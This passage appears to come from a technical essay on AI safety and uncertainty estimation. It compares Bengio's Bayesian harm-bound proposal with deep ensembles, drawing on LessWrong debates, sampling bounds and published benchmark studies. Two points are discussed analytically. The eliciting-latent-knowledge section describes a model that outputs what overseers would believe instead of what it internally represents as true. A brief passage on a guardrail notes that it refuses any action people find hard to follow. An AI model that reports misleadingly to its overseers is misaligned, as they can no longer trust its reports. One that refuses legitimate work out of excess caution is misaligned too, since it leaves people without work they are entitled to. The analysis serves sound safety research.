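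In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded more than his speech had suggested, writing that the problem was one of teaching and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. Newcomers see entire models that work as if by magic, and he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems to explain the parts. Rahimi and Recht's *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) adds that the most important part of rigour is better experiments. It says "empiricism" had wrongly come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work. Two of its examples describe problems that a good benchmark score doesn't reveal. In one, changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers leads training to a dramatically different solution. In the other, an optimiser that lowers training error faster gives worse test error, because people have tuned their models to suit the usual optimiser.

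The two sides disagreed less about theory than about how much a high score explains. LeCun has kept his view. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes him years later mocking people who dismiss engineering and think theory has "some magical properties."

### An ensemble as a few draws from the posterior

AI safety researchers developed a more technical version of the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss each other's work. In the thread on the guaranteed-safety paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's agenda adds little value.

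Suppose the prior is the distribution of networks with random starting weights. The posterior then favours the networks that fit the training data. Training five networks from different random starts also produces networks that fit the data, and Greenblatt considers this a very good approximation to drawing five networks from the posterior. If five exact draws would make a system safer, this ensemble should too. If safety requires a million draws, it is hard to see how the system could defer to the most pessimistic of a million theories and still do anything.

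Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the main advantage of Bayesian methods is how they handle unfamiliar situations. His example was a network that should distinguish types of tank but learns to distinguish night from day. A learner that kept every plausible explanation would keep both "night" and "this type of tank", because both fit the photographs, so its prediction for a tank of that type photographed at noon would be uncertain.

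Greenblatt answered that Bayesian methods have no guarantee on unfamiliar data either. If the prior is the usual one for neural networks, many networks in the posterior will also have learned to tell night from day. In an extreme case where 99% of the posterior relies on the lighting, the Bayesian average will be confidently wrong about the tank at noon, and so will nearly every ensemble. If the designers have a better prior, they can approximate it in ordinary training with a regularisation penalty. Skalse thought the prior was less of a difficulty than keeping track of all the alternatives, and that ensembles of five don't help much with this in practice.

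Greenblatt seems right that Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee anything about unfamiliar data. The harm-bound theorem provides a guarantee only because it assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero. But Greenblatt's suggestion about regularisation answers only half of the objection, because a network will still settle on a single explanation even if a penalty changes which one.

Greenblatt expects ordinary classifiers to be well calibrated on familiar data. He thinks developers can probably keep them calibrated on average as conditions drift by continuing to train on fresh labels. For a hospital that learns the right diagnosis within weeks, this is a serious alternative to a proof. He makes exceptions for very strange inputs and for tasks where nobody can supply good labels, and Bengio's worry is mostly about these two cases.

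Some experience supports the sceptics. In a LessWrong discussion of Bengio's proposal, a former member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, recalled that two methods worked best there in 2021 for estimating uncertainty about what people want: asking the most capable language model how sure it was, and combining about four capable models. Both seemed to do better than Bayesian logistic regression on features taken from a large network, even though this case was small enough for the Bayesian calculation to be practical. This is one person's recollection of unpublished work, but it counts against the common excuse that Bayesian methods lose only because they need too much computation.

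### What a small ensemble can rule out

Greenblatt's claim about draws is precise enough to test with numbers. Suppose N ensemble members are independent draws from the posterior, and each estimates the probability of harm. If every estimate is close to 0, how high could the average over the whole posterior still be?

Greenblatt suggested Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the average of the population. In its familiar form, the probability that the population average exceeds the sample average by ε or more is at most exp(−2Nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

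ε = √(ln 20 / 2N)

For ten members, ε is 0.39, so ten networks that all predict no harm are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a posterior average of up to 39%. For a hundred members, the limit is 12%.

A sharper form of the inequality uses relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and gives a much tighter bound when all the reports are near zero. Harm is hardest to detect when a fraction m of the posterior predicts certain harm and the rest predicts none. N members drawn from the posterior all miss that fraction with probability (1 − m)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/N, so ten members are enough to rule out an average above roughly 0.26, and a hundred are enough to rule out one above 0.03. The sharper form is consistent with Greenblatt's remark that such bounds can't go below 1/N.

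These limits concern the average. The cautious rule in the harm-bound theorem needs every theory whose posterior is above a floor, which was 0.0005 in the earlier example. The chance that a theory at that floor appears at least once among N draws is 1 − 0.9995ᴺ:

| Members | Limit on average harm, familiar form | Limit on average harm, sharper form | Chance of including a theory with posterior 0.0005 |
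|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 95% |

An ensemble of practical size can therefore substitute for a rough Bayesian average, but not for the cautious rule, because it is impractical to train the 6,000 copies of a large model needed for a good chance of including one improbable theory.

Greenblatt accepts that ensembles can't reach such low probabilities but doubts that it matters. One theory that fits the data is "predict harm whenever a human wouldn't understand what is going on", and he doesn't expect its posterior to be very low. A system that obeys every theory of that kind will refuse any action that people find hard to follow. The overcautious guardrail in the explosion game is consistent with this. Another commenter was less worried about such refusals, because an AI that sometimes freezes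 could still do useful research. They worried more that its programmers would gradually lower the caution setting until it acted.

All the figures in the table assume that the members are independent draws from the posterior. Independence is fairly safe if each network has its own random start and nobody selects among the results. It is harder to defend the assumption that training draws from the posterior at all. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it applies to the average over all the networks this training recipe might produce. If the recipe never produces a certain kind of network, an ensemble of any size will miss it, even if the posterior gives it a probability of 10%. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing*, a study of El Niño forecasting, note that deep ensembles do not converge to the true posterior as they grow, because training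 takes every member to a peak. They also cite findings that ensembling methods with proofs of convergence don't beat plain deep ensembles.

### Four advantages of an explicit Bayesian learner

Skalse agreed that a Bayesian learner with the usual neural-network prior should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. He offered four reasons to want one anyway:

1. Approximating the posterior well may take an extremely large ensemble, and a Bayesian learner might do it with far fewer resources.
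2. It may be easier to prove guarantees about how a Bayesian learner learns.
3. A Bayesian learner may make it easier to ask what follows from an event with a very small probability, such as the execution of a particular complicated plan.
4. Its prior may be easier for people to interpret or to reprogram.

Greenblatt found the first three neither promising nor important. He agreed that an interpretable prior would be useful but saw no need for Bayesian methods to get one. If developers could build interpretable predictors as capable as their best models, an ensemble of them would provide most of the benefit, and the achievement would be making the predictors interpretable.

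Given the sampling figures, he seems to have dismissed the first and third too quickly. An explicit posterior could assign a theory a probability of 0.0005 without anyone having to sample it by chance, whereas a ten-member ensemble must give at least 10% to any view it includes. Whether this is worth having depends on the dispute about paralysis. Skalse called the benefits speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse, and had been very sceptical of Bayesian methods until he talked to Bengio.

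Speculative benefits also have to arrive in time. Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics expect the method to be less solid in practice than on paper. They also fear it will come too late to matter, because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. An ensemble is expensive, but it needs no new research.

### Knowing whether a theory predicts harm

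Greenblatt's deeper objection is that the Bayesian method addresses the easier part of the problem. The cautious rule works only if someone can tell what each theory predicts about harm, but a theory that is a large neural network may output only sensor readings or text.

Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a standard illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI may correctly predict a picture of a diamond while also representing internally that the diamond is gone. Its owners can see the prediction, but they want to know whether the diamond is still there. They could train the AI to answer questions about easy cases, where they know the truth, but they would have to hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't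 check.

One commenter asked how an overseer could distinguish a model that is correctly confident that an unfamiliar action is safe from one that only outputs high confidence, since both give the same answer. A posterior over networks doesn't help if every network in it has learned to output what people would believe instead of what is true.

Bengio's defenders pointed to his plan to keep many interpretations of harm under consideration. The sceptics answered that a list of all possible definitions of harm would forbid everything, and that narrowing it to the right ones is about as hard as finding one good definition. A LessWrong post introducing the harm-bound paper by Bengio and colleagues conceded the main point, that the harm estimates would require a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It described the goal as closer to a safety case that includes proofs than to a formal proof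 of safety.

Skalse thought the objection was too general. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without modelling its users, and engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. A world model needs only the variables in the safety specification. Greenblatt replied that existing tools already handle such cases. He expects that checking anything those tools can't handle would require a world model about as capable as the AI.

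In a separate comment, Skalse describes a case in between. Suppose a developer wants to be sure a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human players could try to beat it, but they might overlook a winning strategy. The developer could instead train a second network on the rules of chess, which are much easier to learn than good play, and estimate how often it gets them wrong. A formal proof could then cover every possible strategy under the learned rules.

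That is an improvement over testing the program directly. But the error rate of the rules network is also a test result, measured on positions from a particular source. Skalse concedes that the chess program might steer towards positions where the learned rules are wrong. The proof still relies on testing, but of the rules instead of the program, and the rules are easier to test.

### The ensemble's own guarantee

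The averaging step in a deep ensemble has a theorem of its own. Let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the correct label. The log loss of that prediction is −ln pₘ, which is zero for a certain and correct answer and grows without limit as pₘ approaches zero. The curve of −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Jensen's inequality, a general result about convex functions, then gives

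−ln((p₁ + … + p_M) / M) ≤ (1/M) Σ (−ln pₘ)

The ensemble's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of its members. McAfee and Barnes call this perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. It requires no prior or posterior, and the members don't have to be independent. It holds for every input, wherever the input came from, so it also holds under any distribution shift.

The three networks assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their average prediction is 0.53, which has a log loss of 0.63. Their individual losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, which average 0.97.

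A related result gives the exact size of the improvement. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The same three networks average 0.65, and the ensemble scores 0.44. The difference, 0.22 when calculated from the unrounded scores, is exactly the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the two classes. An engineer can therefore use the members' disagreement to calculate how much better the ensemble scores than its average member, without knowing the right answer.

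McAfee and Barnes observed this in a simulated climate. They trained 100 networks on the years 1850 to 1949 to predict the state of El Niño up to two years ahead, then applied them to simulations running to 2098. As the climate warmed and its patterns shifted, the networks made larger errors and disagreed more with each other, so the ensemble's advantage over a single network grew. The networks' average uncertainty, which forecasters often use as a measure of confidence, became less reliable.

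The theorem guarantees only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average, so the loss can still be high. If all three networks give the correct class a probability of 0.01, the average loss and the ensemble's loss are both 4.6, which satisfies the inequality even though the car hits the obstacle. The ensemble can also do worse than its best member, as in the first example, where its loss was 0.63 and the best member's was 0.11.

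The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex. *Ensembles in machine learning* (Mattei, 2026) treats nonconvex losses, such as the number of errors, as a separate case. For example, if three networks assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct one of two classes, two of the three are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong.

Calibration has no such guarantee either. Suppose two networks are each right 80% of the time, always report a confidence of 0.8, and make their mistakes independently on two equally common classes. When they agree, the ensemble also reports 0.8 but is right 94% of the time, so it is underconfident even though both networks are calibrated.

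The same inequality applies to any weighted average of predictions, including the Bayesian model average. It is a good reason to average several networks instead of trusting one, but it doesn't show whether the networks should come from a posterior or from five ordinary training runs.

### A practitioner's verdict

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, surveyed methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty because he wanted error bars on an AI's model of human values. He tentatively concluded that ensembles work best. They seemed to do better than the other methods on photographs, language modelling and heart scans, though all the methods were close. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, which surprised him. He thought Monte Carlo dropout was silly in theory, but it worked well enough that people kept discussing it.

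Steiner doesn't dismiss Bayesian theory in the survey, and he reported that better approximations to the Bayesian calculation give better results. On a toy problem of fitting a curve to six points, an exact Bayesian network, a good Monte Carlo approximation and an ensemble made similar predictions. Dropout and variational inference were less confident than these near the points and more confident far away from them, which is the opposite of what safety requires. The choice of network architecture also mattered a great deal, and he suggested ensembles that mix architectures, which he had not seen anyone build.

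He was also cautious about the test results, because most comparisons used toy problems, findings didn't always replicate, and different papers used different metrics. A metric can also reward the wrong behaviour. One method trained a digit-reading network to estimate how uncertain its own probabilities were, and it looked impressive on pictures that weren't digits because it became almost completely unsure. But a reader who knows only digits and sees the letter B should think of an 8, or perhaps a squashed 13, and certainly not a 2. A test that rewards maximum uncertainty on every unfamiliar picture would penalise that answer.

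Steiner concluded that the literature was less relevant to alignment than he had hoped. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects the different models one training procedure can produce. It doesn't capture uncertainty about whether the procedure itself was right, which was what Steiner cared about. Human values have no ground-truth labels, so a developer can't test whether an ensemble's or a Bayesian network's confidence about them is justified.

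## Whether deep ensembles are already Bayesian, and whether Bayesian networks are

Wilson and Izmailov think it is a mistake to contrast ensembles with Bayesian methods, as Greenblatt and Skalse both did when they argued over how well a small ensemble can replace a Bayesian learner. Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian model average of a neural network, so every practical method is an approximation. Wilson and Izmailov rank methods by how closely their predictions match the exact average, and they argue that ensembles match it better than several methods that researchers call Bayesian.

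If ensembles approximate the Bayesian average more closely than variational inference does, then the early tests in which they beat variational inference are evidence for Bayesian averaging. A common conclusion from those tests was that Bayesian methods don't work well in deep learning.

### Choosing a few good points

When predictions can be averaged over only 10 to 100 weight settings, the choice of settings matters. The standard approach is to draw them at random from the posterior, but two draws from the same region may give nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little. Wilson and Izmailov prefer settings that fit the data well but give different predictions from one another. Training from different random starts tends to find such settings. A variational approximation usually covers a single region, so even many samples from it give similar predictions.

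A curve-fitting problem illustrates this. It is small enough that ten HMC runs of 500 samples each gave a good reference answer. Variational inference was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data points, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. An ensemble of 50 networks was closer to the reference, and each added network brought it closer.

Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that ensembles have no prior, saying that the usual regularisation penalty is one. They agree with critics that an ensemble never converges on the true posterior, however many members it has, but point out that the Laplace approximation and the usual forms of variational inference don't either. They also concede that ensembles have no good approximation guarantees, but say they know of none for any method in deep learning, except perhaps some kinds of sampling run for an extremely long time.

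These replies show a double standard among the critics. But their defense of the ensemble is that its rivals have the same defects, so an engineer who wants a guarantee can't get one from the ensemble or its rivals.

### Learning the prior from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues make the stronger claim that a deep ensemble computes an exact Bayesian average. Their argument uses empirical Bayes, a family of methods that estimate the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

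Let π be a prior over the weights w, and let q be a distribution meant to approximate the posterior. Variational methods choose q, and here π as well, to maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

ELBO(q, π) = average of log p(D | w) under q − KL(q ‖ π)

The first term rewards weights that fit the training data D. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from π. It is never negative and is zero only when q and π are equal.

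The result needs three assumptions:

1. At least one setting of the weights achieves the highest possible likelihood, and that likelihood is above zero.
2. The prior can be any distribution over the weights.
3. The distributions allowed for q include the posterior that belongs to any optimal prior.

Proposition 1 states that q and π maximise the bound exactly when q puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights and π equals q. In outline, the proof sets the prior π equal to q, which is always possible because the prior is unrestricted. This removes the penalty and leaves only the average fit to the data, which is highest when q uses only the best-fitting weights.

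This q is a true posterior if the ensemble's members all fit the data as well as possible and the prior puts equal weight on each of them and none on any other setting. The members then have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and the ensemble's plain average is the exact Bayesian prediction for that prior.

### What the proposition allows

A single network also satisfies Proposition 1, as long as it fits the data as well as possible. Suppose three such networks give the correct class of a new input probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The equal mixture predicts 0.53 and shows strong disagreement. A prior that puts all its weight on the first network predicts 0.9, and one that puts it all on the third predicts 0.1. Both priors are as optimal as the equal mixture, but neither shows any disagreement. The proposition therefore doesn't favour the ensemble over any of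 its members, even though the ensemble was built to get that disagreement.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that there are infinitely many optimal priors whenever more than one weight setting fits best, that the proposition gives no way to tell which of them yields the best uncertainty estimates, and that one could say such priors trivialise Bayesian inference. They suspect that a more diverse prior would work better. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble matches its uncertainty estimates too. If that holds generally, diversity may matter less than people think, but then the Bayesian reading explains even less of the ensemble's success.

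The first assumption is also easy to violate. A classifier that already gets every training image right can usually raise its likelihood further by scaling up its last layer, so there is no maximum unless something limits the size of the weights. The members' likelihoods must also be equal. If two networks trained on 50,000 images differ in average log loss by only 0.0002, their total losses over the training set differ by 10, and Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, would favour the better network by about 22,000 to 1. The exact posterior would then put almost all its weight on that network, while a real ensemble would still weight the two equally.

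Even if we accept that the ensemble is Bayesian in this sense, it doesn't inherit the safety guarantee of the harm-bound theorem by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. The theorem requires a prior that is fixed before any data arrive and gives the true theory a probability above zero. The ensemble's implied prior comes from the data and gives zero probability to everything except its few members.

### Where ordinary training ends up

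Deep ensembles are not Bayesian under an ordinary prior, chosen in advance. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) study an idealised form of training in which each network moves downhill on the loss in infinitely small steps. They prove that each network ends in a local minimum, and that its probability of reaching a particular minimum equals the probability that its random starting point lies in the region that leads downhill to it.

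If a loss has two valleys and random starts fall into the first 70% of the time, a very large ensemble will have 70% of its members in the first valley and 30% in the second, even if the second fits the data far better. The posterior weights depend on how well each valley fits and how wide it is, and could easily reverse those proportions. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

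Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues correctly reply that the two results don't conflict, because Wild and colleagues hold the prior fixed. But the two papers also describe training differently. Proposition 1 requires every ensemble member to reach the best possible fit, whereas the theorem of Wild and colleagues allows members to stop at any local minimum, including one with a poor fit.

Engineers can repair the convergence. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members together and make them push one another apart. Each step changes the weights wᵢ of member i as follows:

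wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

Here ε is a small step size and k measures how similar two members are. The first term moves a member uphill towards a peak of the posterior, and the second moves it away from nearby members. Every member would climb to the top of its peak if the second term didn't spread them out. With both terms, the distribution of members converges on the posterior as their number grows without limit.

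The gains were small and uneven. On CIFAR-10, the best repulsive ensemble classified 85.9% of the test images correctly, against 85.6% for the plain one. The plain ensemble was best at using its uncertainty to pick out photographs of house numbers, which were not among the trained classes. It scored 0.843, where 1 is perfect, while the repulsive versions scored between 0.79 and 0.84. On small pictures of clothing, the best repulsive versions did better, scoring 0.971 against 0.958 for the plain ensemble.

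Wild and colleagues found much the same with two convergent methods of their own, one that adds random noise to training and one that adds both noise and repulsion. Across eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best average score on three, the method with only noise on three, and the method with both on two. A toy problem with 20 members and a loss with 2,000 valleys shows why. Starting from the same points, the members ended in the same valleys under all three methods, because the noise moved them around within their valleys but not out of them. The proof of convergence covers infinitely many members and unlimited time, and 20 members in 2,000 valleys are far from that limit.

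### Explanations found afterwards

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues derived the ensemble after it had succeeded. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) does the same from a different set of assumptions, under which ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Gillis and Trappenberg, reviewing the field in 2026, still write that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches. They also describe anchored ensembling, in which the engineer regularises each member towards its own random draw from the prior. This approximates the posterior, but because it changes the method, it does not justify the original.

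Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the ensemble from the bootstrap, without treating the weights as Bayesian. The bootstrap is a statistical technique that retrains a model on randomly reweighted versions of the data to see how much its answers change. They prove that, as the data grow, a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty converges on the Bayesian one. They then split the estimate into a part that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set and a part that comes from random starts and shuffling. A deep ensemble measures only the second part, which was the larger one in their experiments.

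The proof assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly and that only one setting of the weights does so. Neural networks break the second condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights that compute the same function. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the networks in the experiments.

The same method now has several derivations whose assumptions differ and partly conflict, which is a reason to be careful with all of them. Researchers who already know that a method works can keep adjusting the assumptions until they can derive it, and then its past success doesn't test the derivation.

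A late derivation can still add assurance if it gives the engineer something new to check. The split by Jain and Bates does this by identifying a source of uncertainty that the ensemble leaves out. A hospital could retrain on reweighted scans to measure that source in its own data. The theorem of Wild and colleagues is similarly useful because it shows that an ensemble will miss a good explanation that random starts rarely reach. Proposition 1 identifies no such failure, so it offers an engineer at most an explanation.

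Another test of a derivation is whether it leads to correct predictions. Wilson and Izmailov read an ensemble as approximating the posterior by a single point at each peak, which implies that filling in the area around each peak should improve the ensemble. They report that MultiSWAG, a method built on this idea, outperformed plain ensembles. Other researchers have since tested the prediction more widely and found that it failed for large ensembles.

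### Filling in the peaks

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, sentences from film reviews, and molecules whose energies the networks had to predict. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. They then turned each one into a Bayesian network in three ways, using a Laplace approximation for the last layer, a more flexible version of that approximation, and SWAG, the method behind MultiSWAG. SWAG continues training and fits a bell curve to the weights it passes through.

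For single networks, the Bayesian versions were clearly better. When five methods were ranked from best (1) to worst (5) by the log probability they gave to the right answers, SWAG's average rank was 1.4 and the ordinary network's was 4.6. With ensembles of 20, the plain ensemble did better, with an average rank of 2.2 against 3.1 for SWAG. Some Bayesian versions stayed slightly ahead, but only on the molecule data. The Bayesian ensembles also kept a small advantage on unfamiliar data, but this came with worse performance on familiar data.

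Jordahn and colleagues looked for a technical fault. Drawing more than 200 samples from each Bayesian network made no difference, and when they used a validation set to weight the ensemble members, the weights came out almost equal. Then, on the two CIFAR datasets, they shrank the bell curves they had added on theoretical grounds towards single points, and the ensembles' predictions improved in nearly every case.

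One explanation is that the bell curves describe the true posterior poorly. Another is that the researchers tuned each network's confidence separately, and an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident. Neither explanation counts against averaging over the true posterior. Testing that approach requires a close approximation to the true posterior.

### The most accurate sampling so far

Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues tried to do this with their HMC runs. They used a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a text network on the film reviews, and very small networks on five regression problems.

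Izmailov and colleagues had to alter the image network and its training so that the Bayesian derivation applied. They replaced batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, because it makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch, so the likelihood is no longer a simple product over examples. They also left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, because the copies don't fit into a valid likelihood.

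Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that Bayesian networks did worse than a single ordinary network unless the posterior was sharpened by raising it to a power greater than one. A power of 10, for example, turns odds of 2 to 1 between two weight settings into odds of 1,024 to 1. Bayes' rule gives no reason to do this. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect mostly to data augmentation and found that the ordinary posterior did well without it. The effect is therefore not evidence against Bayes' rule, but people who augment their images, as most do, are not using the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes.

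HMC eventually converges to the true posterior, so the researchers had to judge whether it had run long enough. They ran three chains on CIFAR-10, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 240. They compared the variation between chains with the variation inside each one. A ratio near 1 means a single chain shows about as much variation as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on the film reviews. For some weights the ratio was very large, so the chains had explored different parts of the weight space even though they made mostly the same predictions.

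No check of this kind is conclusive. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a region holding most of the posterior could remain undiscovered, and Jordahn and colleagues note that later researchers have questioned whether the chains covered the whole posterior.

On familiar data the result was good for the theory. HMC beat an ensemble of 50 networks in accuracy and in log probability on all three classification datasets, while calibration error was about the same. (On corrupted images its accuracy fell below the ensemble's.) The researchers then used HMC as a reference and measured how far cheaper methods were from it on CIFAR-10:

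| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as HMC | Average difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

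Stochastic-gradient samplers add noise to training steps computed on small batches of data and save some of the networks produced along the way. They need much less computation than HMC but are biased. The last column shows the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, averaged over the test images.

Wilson and Izmailov are therefore right that the ensemble is closer to the reference than variational inference is, but this doesn't hold for Bayesian methods in general. The best sampler is closer than the ensemble, and the basic one is about as close. Even HMC chains disagree with one another on 6% of the labels (top row), so some of the ensemble's 8.5% disagreement may be noise in the reference.

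Closeness to the posterior did not guarantee good calibration. The ensemble and variational inference had the best-calibrated confidence on CIFAR-10, while the samplers more closely matched HMC's confidence, including its tendency to be lower than its accuracy justified. The prior or the model was probably slightly wrong, as a Bayesian can argue. If so, the exact posterior is only as trustworthy as a prior that people chose mostly for convenience.

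### Applying theorems to approximations

A theorem about the exact posterior can still apply to an approximation if we know how far apart the two are. When the total variation distance between two predictions is d, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most d. An engineer could add d to the approximate risk to get an upper bound on the exact risk.

The distances in the HMC study are too large for this to be much use. If the exact average gave a 1% risk of harm, an approximation at the ensemble's distance of 0.115 could give anything from 0 to 12.5%. That distance is also an average over familiar photographs, so the distance for a particular image could be larger. Measuring it took an HMC run, which would need too much compute for a large model. The convergence proofs don't bound the distance, because they describe only the limit. Wild and colleagues note that nobody has derived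 a speed of convergence for posteriors with as many peaks as those in deep learning.

The results that carry over are about the computation people actually run. One is the inequality for an ensemble's log loss, which *JUCAL* (2026) also uses to justify ensembles. This inequality doesn't limit the risk of harm.

For Bengio's cautious rule, even a very accurate approximation might not be enough. Suppose a method reproduced the posterior exactly, except that it omitted one theory whose probability was 0.0005 and shared that probability among the rest. Its predictions would differ from the exact average by at most 0.0005, while the HMC chains differ from one another by 0.074, so comparing its predictions with theirs would not reveal the omission. If the missing theory were the only one that predicted the harm, the rule would allow the action.

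## How deep ensembles and Bayesian networks compare when the data change

Practical Bayesian networks are too far from the exact posterior for theorems about it to predict how they will behave on a new kind of input, so this behavior has to be measured in experiments. Researchers train ensembles and Bayesian networks on the same examples, change the test data in a known way, and measure how much accuracy each method loses and whether its confidence falls to match.

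### Corrupted photographs

The belief that deep ensembles perform best when the data change comes largely from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia and colleagues compared a few popular methods on shifted data. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, that study found that deep ensembles did best and variational inference did worst. Later researchers have reused its image tests, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 are given clean photographs, corrupted photographs and pictures of house numbers.

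Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the corrupted photographs. They used a signed version of the expected calibration error, which drops the absolute value:

signed error = Σ (nₘ / n) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)

The sum over the bins is then overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means the network is overconfident, and a positive value means it is underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues consider overconfidence the worse fault where safety is at stake. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, but the researchers found that most models err in one direction almost everywhere.

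The signed error and the accuracy together give each method's average confidence, here on clean photographs and at the highest level of corruption:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 90.6% |
| Variational inference | 89.8% | 94.4% | 58.4% | 85.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 77.0% |
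| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0% | 84.1% | 72.8% | 64.6% |

The earlier result holds for the methods it covered. When the images were corrupted, the variational network's accuracy fell 31 points but its confidence fell only 9, while the ensemble's accuracy fell 21 points and its confidence fell 13. But the Bayesian method SWAG was almost perfectly calibrated on the corrupted images, and the ensemble was overconfident by 7.5 points.

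Part of SWAG's advantage came from being underconfident by 4 points on clean photographs, so its accuracy could fall 4 points more than its confidence before it became overconfident. The ensemble of SWAG networks had the confidence that most closely followed the fall in accuracy, dropping 19.5 points while accuracy dropped 21. But on clean photographs its average confidence was only 84% when it was right 94% of the time, so a car using it would more often brake when it didn't need to.

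Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with the HMC samples from Izmailov and colleagues. SWAG (average distance 0.130) and dropout (0.132) came closer to HMC than the ensemble did (0.144), while basic variational inference was farther away (0.161). Like the stochastic-gradient samplers, then, SWAG and dropout are low-compute Bayesian methods that match HMC better than an ensemble does.

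### Changes from real applications

Blur and noise added by a computer may be a poor guide to what happens when a system moves to a new place. Seligmann and colleagues therefore turned to WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift comes from the application. They used six:

- photographs of 182 kinds of animals, from camera traps at new locations;
- satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, from later years;
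- microscope images of cells under 1,139 genetic treatments, from new laboratory batches;
- satellite images from Africa, from which the network estimates how wealthy an area is;
- online comments, which the network classifies as toxic or not;
- product reviews by new reviewers, from which it predicts the star rating.

On the animal photographs, a single ordinary network was right 70.8% of the time at new locations, and its confidence was 14 points too high. An ensemble was right 75.2% of the time and only 1.5 points too confident. SWAG and variational inference fell in between, with confidence 12 and 9 points too high. Ensembles of Bayesian networks did about as well as the plain ensemble. An ensemble of variational networks, for example, was right 74.8% of the time and 1.2 points too confident. On this dataset, most of the improvement came from training several networks, and making each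 one Bayesian added little.

On the satellite images of buildings, Seligmann and colleagues scored each method on the region of the world where it did worst. There, the ensemble was 34% accurate, against 31% for the single network, and half as overconfident. But its average confidence was still 61%, 27 points above its accuracy. A developer who chose the ensemble because it did better in this comparison would still have a system that was wrong about two times out of three in that region.

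Variational inference did poorly on the cell data. The task is very hard because there are 1,139 possible answers. The ensemble got 12.2% right, the single network 8.3%, and the best of four settings for the variational network 4.6%. The researchers tried narrower priors and weaker regularisation, but neither made the variational network competitive.

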